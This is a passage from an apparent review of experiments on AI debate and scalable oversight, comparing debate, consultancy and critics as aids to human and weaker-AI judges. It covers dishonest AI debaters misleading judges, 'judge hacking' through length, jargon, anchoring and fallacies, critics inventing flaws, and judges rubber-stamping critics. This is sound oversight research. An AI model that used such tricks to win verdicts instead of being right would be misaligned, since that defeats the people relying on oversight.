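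The task uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Experimenters mostly pick hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but everyone got right with unlimited time. The judge sees the question and two answers, one right and one tempting but wrong, and each debater defends one of them.

The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people who knew a text to write a convincing case for each answer, then showed both cases to people who had not read the whole text. The arguments did not make these judges more accurate. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without arguments as with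 them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The stories were science fiction, about 28,000 characters long, and the judge could not read them. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlighted exact quotations so that the judge knew they were real. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Each turn, the two debaters' speeches appeared at the same time, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have given them away.

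Judges picked the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the assigned consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the difference disappeared.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that AI debaters improved human judges' accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the debater used the one that a second copy of the model rated most persuasive. After three rounds, the judges were right 88% of the time, compared with a direct-answer baseline of 60%.

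| Who argued | No argument | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues estimated that someone who had read the story would get about 92.5% of such questions right, because a few of the questions are ambiguous or faulty. If the same figure applies to Khan and colleagues' questions, debate raised accuracy by 28 of the 32.5 points between an unaided judge and a reader of the story, or 86% of the gap.

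Accuracy doesn't measure how sure the judges were. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. One who continues twice and ends 95% sure scores −0.17 if right and −4.42 if wrong, so a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. Judges in the other three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, so they would have scored better by saying 50% at once, even though they picked the right answer at least 74% of the time.

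Khan and colleagues' evidence that more persuasive debaters lead to truer verdicts, as their title claims, comes from AI judges. GPT-4 Turbo judged more accurately as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. It judged less accurately as consultants became more persuasive. The human judges saw debaters of only one strength. The nearest evidence from people comes from Michael and colleagues, who compared GPT-4 with skilled humans as debaters and consultants. Judges' accuracy was 78% with GPT-4 debaters and 84% with human debaters, while in consultancy it was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with humans. Either difference could be due to chance.

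### Verified quotations and the search for evidence

The judges in these experiments couldn't see the full story, but they received passages from it along with the arguments. Part of the gain may come from having someone find the relevant passages, which a good search tool could also do.

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. Arguments gave the dishonest side more opportunity to mislead. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their human experiments because people find quotations alone hard to read, and nobody has run the same comparison with human judges.

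Other results also suggest that finding evidence matters a great deal. Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters and often repeated earlier quotations. Judges did no better with these AI debates than with consultancy. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues' judges also went wrong most often when the honest debater chose poor quotations.

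But debate judges were more accurate than consultancy judges despite seeing only 61% as much of the story, so the amount of text can't explain debate's advantage. Human consultants quoted more per round than debaters did, and their sessions lasted longer. The opponent seems to help by quoting the passage that the other side would rather leave out. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

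The passages also have to be genuine. Verifying quotations creates the situation in Milgrom and Roberts's model, where each party can hide evidence but not forge it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who can't see the real story would have no way to tell.

An organiser should therefore expect the most from debate when the evidence is too long for the judge to read and software or a clerk can check each quotation against the source. If the judge can read all the evidence in the time available, debaters have little to retrieve. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that AI judges reliably did better with debate than with the direct-answer baseline only when they could not see the article.

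A verified quotation can still mislead if it omits the next sentence, so the opponent needs access to the same source and a chance to reply.

### How long to let them argue

Nobody has shown that long debates help human judges. A second round made no difference to Parrish and colleagues' judges. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds before AI judges, and accuracy was highest after one or two. With more rounds, the strongest judge stayed accurate but a weaker one became less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that AI judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

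Judges can also stop too soon. In a third of the debates that judges decided wrongly in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the argument the judge had just accepted. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. The evidence for this rule is limited, since it comes from only about eight debates, but the rule adds little work.

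Letting judges question the debaters may not be worth the effort. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges were equally accurate whether they asked questions between rounds or read a finished transcript. Using transcripts also requires fewer debates, because any number of people can read the same one.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Few people have a prior opinion about an obscure science-fiction story. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People judging a public dispute often start much further from 50%.

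Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people had firm views. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 judges who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Both copies cited sources that the experimenters had supplied, and the judge could question either copy.

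Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, with an assigned side, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Rahman and colleagues report the largest benefit for judges with mainstream views, who were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%, so about half of the difference is harm done by the consultant. Sceptical judges gained about as much from debate, from 62.0% to 69.0%, but they also improved after consultancy, from 59.3% to 64.3%. Rahman and colleagues treat the 4.7-point gap between sceptical judges' final accuracy in the two formats as possible chance in the main text (p = 0.2), but describe it as significant in a figure caption.

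The consultancy results also show how easily a single adviser can move people in either direction. When a judge was wrong and the consultant argued for the truth, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time. When a judge was right and the consultant argued for a falsehood, the judge gave up the right answer 51% of the time, or 60% among judges with mainstream views. With mainstream judges, 8.6% of debates ended with the judge switching from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

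Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, though not by enough to rely on. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, which is slightly better than that baseline, but 0.335 after consultancy, where they heard only one adviser, which is worse than the baseline.

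Each person judged several claims, and some may have improved with practice. The human results also cover only COVID-19, because Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims only with AI judges. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated particular participants were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such a persona.

### Judges who start below chance

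*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) looked at mistaken beliefs about less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Each person judged only one question. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, made three statements of up to 100 words each. They had no hidden text to quote from, so nothing they cited was verified.

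In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it had paid for research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. One debater described Concorde's commercial service. The other replied that the government could not have banned something that didn't yet work.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group started below 50% because of the study's design. Before the specific question, participants said whether they believed, for example, that supersonic aircraft exist. Carro and colleagues balanced the sample so that about half held the wrong general belief, and they wrote each false statement to fit that belief. People who think supersonic aircraft have never flown are likely to reject the true statement that the government banned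 them. The table gives the number of people in each group who were right.

| Format and general belief | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 29 (62%) | 33 (70%) | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, mistaken belief | 45 | 9 (20%) | 20 (44%) | 13 | 2 |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 29 (60%) | 28 (58%) | 10 | 11 |
| Consultancy, mistaken belief | 32 | 12 (38%) | 11 (34%) | 6 | 7 |

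After debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. The difference remained significant after Carro and colleagues adjusted for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.028). Some of the 19 may simply have been unsure and answered differently the second time. If everyone had been equally likely to switch, the 23 switches would have split about 14 to 9 in favour of the truth, because more people began with the wrong answer. That would account for four or five of the 15 right answers gained overall. Carro and colleagues had no control group to measure how many people would have switched without a debate.

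Accuracy after the gain was also modest, with 53 of 92 answers correct, which is not reliably better than chance. Two further groups read debates and answered before discussing them with other judges. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither increase was significant after adjustment.

Carro and colleagues found a significant gain after debate and none after consultancy, but showing that debate is better requires comparing the two directly. They report that comparison for one of their AI judges but not for people. From the counts in the table, 58% of people were right after debate and 49% after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.25). Comparing how much each group changed gives a stronger result (p is about 0.03, unadjusted for multiple tests), but the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The human evidence therefore leans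 towards debate but is not conclusive.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate on one question helped people answer another on the same subject. Another 89 people answered a question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question. Someone who had read about the flight ban, for instance, was asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% accuracy of people who answered the debated question after reading the debate. With groups this small, though, the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

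Judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. In a pooled sample of debate judges, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident and 75.0% of those who were at least 85% confident. The last group made up only 27.6% of the judgments. In Khan and colleagues' study, 94% of verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right, and these covered 65% of the questions. Verified quotations may account for some of the difference between that study and the pooled sample. An organiser who plans to act only on confident verdicts should first measure the error rate on similar questions, because judges who feel at least 85% sure may be wrong a quarter of the time.

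Judges' confidence is a worse guide to accuracy after consultancy than after debate. With consultancy, confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell slightly. With debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. At least one is debatable. They count it as true that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs, but whether it has depends on what counts as an organ. They classified people who disagreed with the statement as having mistaken beliefs.

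### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues had eight AI models judge the same debates. Most of the models could already answer the questions correctly, so they started out far more accurate than the human participants.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
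| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant; Claude Sonnet 4's drop had a p-value of 0.068. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell slightly more after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, but did not differ significantly between the two formats.

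The order of the arguments caused most of the losses among the three small models at the bottom of the table. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders, so the table averages the two. Someone who ran each debate in only one order could have concluded that debate helped Llama or that it made Llama much less accurate, depending on which order they used.

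To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a particular general belief. When told to hold the wrong one, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% accuracy to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. People with mistaken beliefs rose from 20% to 44%. The models' results are hard to interpret because the instructions told each model to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the viewpoint may just have been playing its assigned role.

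Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it tells judges something they don't know. People unfamiliar with Concorde could learn about it from the debate, but a model trained on text about it had little to gain, and the debate could still lead it to abandon a right answer.

### An adviser who is usually right

In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned the sides. Open consultancy is a harder baseline to beat when the adviser is usually right.

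Michael and colleagues' results show how much this matters. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right 60% of the time with a dishonest consultant. Their average accuracy was 74%, which implies that they were right about 88% of the time with an honest one. If consultants chose their own side and were right on 90% of questions, the same judges would be right about 85% of the time (0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%), as good as the 84% they achieved with debate. Debate would be more accurate only if the consultant were right less than about 86% of the time, assuming that judges trusted the consultant no more than before.

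People may well trust an adviser more when they know it is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

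GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After about 1,700 hours of research in total, participants were right on 73% with the list and 74% without it. They would have done as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer unread.

Doing the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many participants treated the absence of contrary evidence as support. One wrote that nothing they found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", so it had to be right. The points GPT-4 suggested were also of mixed quality. On the 12 questions it got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

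In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions, and half of them also read a one-turn debate in which the model argued for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, significantly worse, and those who also read the debates scored 73%, about the same as the model.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI model had beaten both the model and unaided people on general-knowledge questions. Participants were most accurate when they didn't talk to the model, and conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter on average (4.5 turns versus 5.6). People may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern would also arise if they answered what they already knew and otherwise accepted what the model said. That strategy beats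 either the person or the model alone, even if nobody detects any of the model's errors. It protects less against those errors as questions get harder and people can answer fewer of them on their own.

A full debate with several rounds and verified evidence might do better, but these experiments did not test one. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any method of helping human judges had beaten open consultancy with a leading AI model. An organiser should therefore include that comparison in a trial run, by checking how often people would be right if they simply accepted the AI's answer. It also seems sensible to hide that answer from judges until they have given their verdict, since a judge who knows which side the AI favours may read the whole debate as a reason to agree with it.

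## Using a weaker AI model as the judge

Comparing judges' answers with the AI's own is slow when the judges are people, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges instead, which let them make about 5 million model calls across nine tasks. AI judges also have a practical use, since companies already train models partly on other models' ratings.

An AI judge is a rough substitute for a person. Carro and colleagues' debates improved the accuracy of people but not of small AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training on a weaker judge's verdicts, and notes that its judge and the model it oversees have similar architectures and training data. A person overseeing a far more capable system might make quite different mistakes.

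Many experiments with AI judges also change what the judge lacks. A judge who hasn't read the story being debated lacks facts, while a judge who reads a computer program has all the facts but may lack the skill to tell whether the program works. Debaters can help the second judge only by pointing out something the judge could have found alone but didn't.

### Kenton and colleagues' mixed results

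Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024, using nine tasks. In three, they hid an article from the judge. In five others, they showed the judge everything, and the questions covered mathematics and coding, logic, graduate-level science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The ninth task used images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

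On the five text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, whether debate helped depended on the judge model. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than when answering directly, GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to gain from them because it was as capable as the debaters.

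These judges normally gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning. Asking them to reason first left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, perhaps because a weak judge's reasoning replaced the better reasoning in the debate. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that the models' training had prepared them to answer questions rather than assess arguments.

They then let the adviser choose its side, which it did correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges in open consultancy were at least as accurate overall as judges in the matching form of debate. But when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often if an opponent argued against it. When the adviser was right, judges were somewhat less accurate with an opponent present.

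### Critics that are free to agree

A critic partly avoids that problem, because it doesn't have to attack a right answer. Elasky and colleagues cite two earlier studies showing that critics can help human evaluators. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found the same for code written by AI. The critics also invented flaws. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so a critic doesn't necessarily keep up with the model it examines.

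Elasky and colleagues tested critics with AI judges in May 2026. The proposer and critic were copies of the same model, and the judge was a weaker model. After the critic said whether it agreed with the solution, the proposer and critic made further speeches. They compared this setup with open consultancy.

The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The last column of the table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, in percentage points.

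| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

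The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not. The 14-point gain on code depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions to distrust the proposer and look for a failing input. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy and the gain shrank to 7.3 points.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate. For Claude Opus 4.5, acceptance of wrong grids fell from about 70% to 47%. But a judge that still accepts nearly half of the wrong answers can't be the only check on them.

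The later speeches added no measurable benefit. In the three pairings that gained from debate, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Stopping after the opening statement cost about a quarter to a half as much per task as a full debate. Adding a second consultant did not help the way the critic did. It made no significant difference on the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points on the smaller one.

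### What the judge does with a criticism

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check whether the criticism is correct instead of just summarising it.

In one programming problem, a judge did this well. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of linked nodes, with a given number of nodes and subtree sizes that added up to a given total. A node's subtree is the node plus everything below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, from a root with two children (3 + 1 + 1), but the proposed program rejected only totals below 3. Qwen3.5-35B, judging alone, worked through the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried an input that neither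 side had tested and saw that the resulting tree had the wrong total.

The gpt-oss-20B judge made an error on a different problem. For an input of 0, the correct output was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic identified this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table that wrongly attributed a special rule for zero to the program, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

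To see how common each pattern was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. Among correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B checked 67% of the time when it saw only the solution and 16% when it also saw the critic's opening. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61% to 25%. The judges that gained from debate checked at least 91% of the time when a critic was present. No person tested how reliable these labels were, but small labelling errors could not explain differences this large.

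Checking matters because critics still invent flaws. They rarely objected to correct solutions on the logic puzzles but did so more often on code, where a wrong account of what a program does can convince a judge that isn't running it. In one case, the critic's account of a correct program left out a line that updated a counter, and the critic concluded that the program failed. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated the same account.

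### Mathematics and the minimum ability of the judge

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote their account of the experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and added competition mathematics. They now put more weight on a minimum level of ability, which varies by subject. Below that level, a judge summarises arguments instead of checking them. They count debate as helping two of the three mathematics pairings. The table shows the judges' macro-F1.

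| Pairing | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate's gains look smaller when compared with a judge that sees only the solution. Consultancy made all three judges worse, because the proposer talked them into accepting wrong answers. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but did no better than the solution alone. Only the larger Qwen pairing improved on that baseline. On code and logic, the three pairings that gained also beat the solution-only baseline, by 15 to 19 points, so those gains don't depend on consultancy being a weak comparison.

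The minimum ability is hard to identify in advance. Skill at solving the problems is a poor measure of it, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only one logic puzzle in eight but gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. If we can only find out whether a judge is capable enough by testing whether debate helps it, the threshold is no use for deciding when to use debate.

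The rewrite also weakens the claim about checking. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, and the other two judges showed similar drops. Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better judgment, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping" it. Even an independent judge should show some drop, because critics tend to fail on the harder problems. But a judge can write out a check on nearly every problem and still reach the same conclusion as the critic. The judge and critic also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may have had the same blind spots.

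### A grader or an adversary

Julian Michael, who led the earlier study of human debates about stories, objected that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". He argued that a critic that may agree is a second opinion, whereas research on overseeing more capable AI needs to test what happens when the parties really are opposed.

Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate isn't adversarial, but defended it as a fair comparison with open consultancy, where the adviser also says what it believes. They also described how training could give the critic a reason to find errors. When the two debaters disagree, the one the judge sides with gains and the other loses. When they agree, neither gains, and both lose if the solution is wrong. They plan to train models on this version and on a strictly adversarial one.

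Michael's objection limits what the experiment can show. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can use an honest and more capable critic, but it is little evidence about a critic that is trying to get a bad answer accepted. In this format, such a critic only has to agree with the answer. Requiring the critic to oppose every answer removes that option, but the critic then attacks every right answer too.

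He also questioned macro-F1, which can favour a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that guessing at the observed rates on the larger Qwen code pairing would favour debate by about 1 point, compared with the 14 they measured. The pattern was similar for plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points in the three code and logic pairings that gained, and by an insignificant 1.3 and 0.6 in the other two.

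### When the gap is too large

All of these judges were only moderately weaker than the models they judged. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings to estimate what happens with larger gaps. Elo ratings are used in chess to predict results from past games, and a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven. The paper compares each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, with how well the model judged or argued.

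On the set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges picked the right side more often, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling the judges. On one of the other three sets, neither the judges' ability nor the debaters' made much difference. Each set had only 20 questions.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight succeeds when people use a trusted model to check a stronger one, possibly in several steps, with each newly checked model overseeing the next. With a total gap of 400 points, debate succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 9% to 14% for three other oversight games, such as looking for hidden faults in code. A judge choosing between two debaters at random is right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher figure doesn't show that it works better. The 400-point estimate is an extrapolation,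 since the models they tested were at most 274 points apart.

A very weak judge may do better with advisers who cooperate than with advisers who debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, this method beat debate by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judges but did 2.8% to 3.7% worse than debate for stronger ones. With a second pair of advisers, the results did not vary significantly with the judge's ability. Cooperation also removes the opponent, so if both advisers settle on the same mistake, the judge may never hear an objection. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines where debate fails.

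### An audit before use

Neither the size of the gap nor the judge's problem-solving ability reliably predicts whether debate will help, so it makes sense to test whether it does. Elasky and colleagues recommend a trial on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong. The organiser records the judge's verdicts when it sees only the answers, and the critic's verdicts on the same answers. The organiser then shows the judge the critic's opening and counts how often the judge does its own checking.

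The larger Qwen pairing illustrates the scoring. Out of every 100 programs, about 26 were wrong. The judge alone caught 9 of these and wrongly rejected 5 good programs, while the critic caught 19 and wrongly rejected 3 or 4. That gives a macro-F1 of 0.66 for the judge and 0.86 for the critic, so the critic's assessments contain information the judge could use. The next table applies the same calculation to all five pairings, with critic scores calculated from the error counts that Elasky and colleagues report.

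| Pairing | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge checks when critic is present | Decision | Judge with critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 97% | Use critic | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 0.72 | 0.90 | 100% | Use critic | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 0.62 | 0.74 | 100% | Use critic | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 16% | Judge alone | 0.77 |
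| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 25% | Judge alone | 0.75 |

The decisions necessarily fit the results in the last column, because Elasky and colleagues derived the two conditions from these same five pairings. The conditions also held or failed together every time, so we don't know what happens when a good critic faces a judge that doesn't check, or when a careful judge hears a poor critic. An organiser should also measure the result in the last column, which takes only one more verdict per answer and directly tests whether the critic helps.

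The last column also stays close to the critic's own score. If the organiser trusts the critic, using its verdict directly would work about as well and cost less. A judge is useful because the critic might be mistaken or dishonest, so the audit should include some persuasive but false criticisms of correct answers and some false assurances about wrong ones. A judge that accepts most of them offers little protection, however often it appears to check. Reviewers should also confirm that the judge's checks are real, since gpt-oss-20B's invented rule for zero would look like a check to someone who didn't read the code.

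A trial needs enough answers to detect the gain that matters. With 120 logic puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 14-point gain ran from about 6 to 23 points. Even with nearly 1,000 programming problems, Elasky and colleagues could reliably detect only gains of about 3 to 5 points or more.

The mix of right and wrong answers should match the mix expected in use. When 26% of programs were wrong, about 85% of the larger Qwen critic's objections were correct. If only 5% of programs were wrong and the critic's error rates stayed the same, about 45% of its objections would be correct.

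The labels need checking as well. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, judges' false positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to errors in the benchmark, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks. A later review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. The instructions for one task specified a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test required one day fewer. A program that followed the instructions failed the test, so a judge who correctly approved it was marked wrong.

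An organiser should also try a better judge before adding a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's score on the solution alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, which was most of the gain the smaller judge got from the critic. With the critic's opening added, both judges scored 0.85.

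## Keeping rhetoric from deciding the verdict

Even a capable judge may favour whichever side sounds more impressive. Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking", taken from Voudouris and colleagues (2026), for winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. A debater who knows that a judge mistakes length for thoroughness can win with longer speeches, without saying anything false.

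Debate gives an opponent a reason to object, but the same judge evaluates the objection. If a debater misquotes a date, the opponent can point to the source and the judge can check the quote against it. If technical vocabulary sways the judge, the opponent has no error to point to, and a short, plain reply may look weak. The opponent could use technical vocabulary too, but the verdict would then depend partly on who used it better.

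### Debates about four detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tricks sway human judges. The debates covered four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both knew the story's facts and were told not to invent any. The judges read only the debate.

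Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for 68 in total. The altered versions changed one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways. In the anchoring versions, the debater kept returning to one early fact as the standard for weighing everything else. In the fallacy versions, the debater used faulty reasoning, such as treating two explanations as the only possible ones. In the jargon versions, the debater described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms, and in the length versions, the debater said more. Half of the altered versions changed the side accusing the culprit and half changed the other side, so Liu and colleagues could separate the effect of the trick from the effect of being right.

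The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate, with a 50-cent bonus for identifying the culprit. On average, the manipulations shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds of manipulation ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, because only 72 to 76 people saw each kind.

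| Manipulated side | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half of the 17-point gap between the last two rows. The first row complicates the result, because the first speaker's case was no more popular when manipulated than in the plain debates. This could be due to chance, since that row has only 72 judges. Still, the experiment gives firmer evidence about moving a trick from one side to the other than about adding one to a plain debate.

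The effect did not show up in overall accuracy, because the tricks helped the true side as often as the false one. Judges were right between 51% and 52% of the time in both the plain and the altered debates.

### How large the effect would be elsewhere

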